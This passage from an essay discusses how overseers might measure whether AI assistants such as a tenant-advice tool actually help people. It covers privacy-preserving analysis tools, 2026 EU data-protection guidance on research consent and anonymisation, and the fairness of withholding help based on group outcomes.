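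The Google study describes what people asked for and how, not whether the images helped them. Clio has the same limit. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that the tool never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. Each study also draws its own random sample, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks if it ever supported research that follows people over time. These protections therefore also prevent an overseer from finding out what happened to users.

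Without that link, even research on benefits has to rely on the transcript. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations. METR used its share to estimate how much time programmers save, comparing how long tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Those estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of programmers. But nobody in the pilot could read the conversations, so errors caused by a badly worded question were hard to catch. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected such an error.

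A survey that people agree to take comes closer to measuring outcomes. The terms for Interviewer, Anthropic's survey tool, allow the company to combine someone's answers with summaries of their Claude use and to compare the same person's answers across several surveys. An overseer could add questions about rent or health to a tool like this, and choose at random who gets the assistant so that there is a comparison group.

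An overseer who already has outcomes could also use a tool like Clio to explain them. The tool could answer the same questions about the transcripts of tenants who kept their homes and those who lost them, and report how often each fault appeared in each group. The questions must allow the answer "no problem", because Anthropic warns that Claude will find fault with every conversation if asked to.

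### Consent and European law in 2026

In the European Union, this kind of follow-up falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of national regulators, issued two relevant drafts in 2026.

A company that collected a conversation to answer a tenant's question can't freely reuse it for another purpose. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), regulators presume that research is compatible with the original purpose, but the company still needs a legal basis for the research, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the risk to users.

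How privacy rules apply to checking an assistant depends largely on whether the checking counts as research. The EDPB lists six signs of research, including a systematic method, ethical standards, independent and qualified researchers, and results that others can examine. A start-up that studies bias in AI models with a university and publishes the findings qualifies, but a retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not. A developer that published a trial of its tenant assistant would probably resemble the start-up, while one that privately compared success rates to choose its next version might be closer to the retailer, so the rules seem to favour overseers who publish.

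Researchers must decide beforehand how long they will keep the data, or at least how they will set that period. They can keep it for later studies in a named field, but not for unspecified future research. An overseer waiting for six-month outcomes could meet these conditions more easily than a company that wants to keep every conversation in case it proves useful.

Health data has extra protection. Researchers need explicit consent to use it unless a law authorises the research or the person has plainly made the information public. This also affects AI assistants that aren't medical, because a tenant may mention depression while explaining why the rent is late.

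Consent must be free, so a company generally can't make people agree to research follow-up in order to use its assistant. Paying people to answer reduces non-response, but it can also undermine free consent. The EDPB says this is more likely if the payment is a significant part of someone's regular income. A tenant two months behind on rent may find even a modest sum hard to refuse.

People often can't know when they first consent what later studies will be about. The EDPB accepts broad consent to an area of research, such as housing advice, if extra safeguards make up for the vagueness. It also accepts dynamic consent, where researchers ask again before each new study. Asking again suits research on AI assistants, because the model may have changed since a tenant first agreed. But each new request gives people another chance to drop out.

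The second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), explains when data is anonymous and so outside the GDPR. Data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere or infer something specific about an individual. A follow-up file fails the linkage test by design, because it is used to connect a tenant with a later court result. Averages over large groups could pass all three tests. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it, so coded records may be anonymous for an independent research institute but still personal for the company that can decode them.

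These rules may change. The consultation on the anonymisation draft ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The EU is also revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would define scientific research in that law for the first time (Wyber, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, 2026). The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In late November, Science Europe was still urging changes to the definition of research ahead of the final negotiations (*Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*), so the existing law continues to apply.

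### Losing help because of other people's results

Differential privacy and consent protect the people whose records go into an average, but not a tenant who never took part and loses access to the assistant because of the result. That tenant may have a strong defence and be fully able to present it. It seems unfair to treat them as a typical member of a group of strangers, because people generally have a claim to be judged on their own conduct and circumstances.

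Supporters of judging by outcomes can answer that the overseer is judging the AI, not the person. A hospital that stops using a drug after a failed trial isn't judging its patients. Similarly, finding that an assistant doesn't help tenants who rent from companies doesn't accuse those tenants of anything. This answer works well when the overseer fixes the assistant or replaces it for everyone.

The argument that the overseer is judging only the assistant is less convincing when the overseer withholds help from some people and not others. In the invented trial, company tenants did 3 points worse with the assistant than without it. Suppose that is the true effect, and that out of every 100 such tenants, the assistant saves the homes of 5 and causes 8 others to lose theirs. Withholding it protects the 8, but the 5 then lose their homes because of how the assistant affects other people.

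However, nobody can tell the 5 from the 8, so the overseer cannot treat each tenant individually. Offering the assistant to everyone would also sacrifice some tenants for others, and it would sacrifice more of them than withholding it would. The overseer can at least let tenants decide for themselves by telling them that people renting from companies did slightly worse with the assistant and pointing them to a human adviser. This respects the tenant who has good reason to expect a better result, but it is a poor solution if the possible harm is severe or the tenant is in no state to weigh it.

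The answer fails completely when the overseer rations help by success rates instead of by how much the help changes outcomes. Suppose an assistant backed by human lawyers can take only half of its applicants.

| Tenants with | Keep home with help | Keep home without help | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| small debts | 80% | 75% | +5 points |
| large debts | 40% | 20% | +20 points |

An overseer who wanted an impressive success rate would choose tenants with small debts. Tenants with larger debts would be turned away because people like them tend to lose, even though the help does four times as much for them. The overseer would then be judging the tenants rather than the AI. Choosing tenants by how much the help does for them avoids this, although a tenant with a small debt who is turned away could still complain of being treated as one of a group.

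Some traits are a bad basis for withholding help, even when the help really does affect groups differently. The self-help website in Arizona appeared to harm Hispanic tenants. Hiding it from them might have protected some, but it would have denied people help because of their ethnicity and left the website's fault unfixed. If the researchers guessed correctly that some tenants did enough to provoke the landlord but not enough to win, the harm depends on whether a tenant can see the case through. The overseer could ask every tenant whether they can, and offer a lawyer to those who can't.

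Asking people about their circumstances makes their treatment more individual, but it requires them to reveal more about themselves. A tenant who wants to be treated as an exception may have to explain an illness or let a stranger read the conversation. The overseer can leave that choice to the tenant by applying the group's result unless the tenant offers facts that might change it.

European law on personal data may also apply when group results are used to make decisions about individuals. According to the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect as well as its content. A success rate for company tenants doesn't describe any particular person, but if a company uses it to decide what help one tenant can have, that tenant could argue that it has become information about them.
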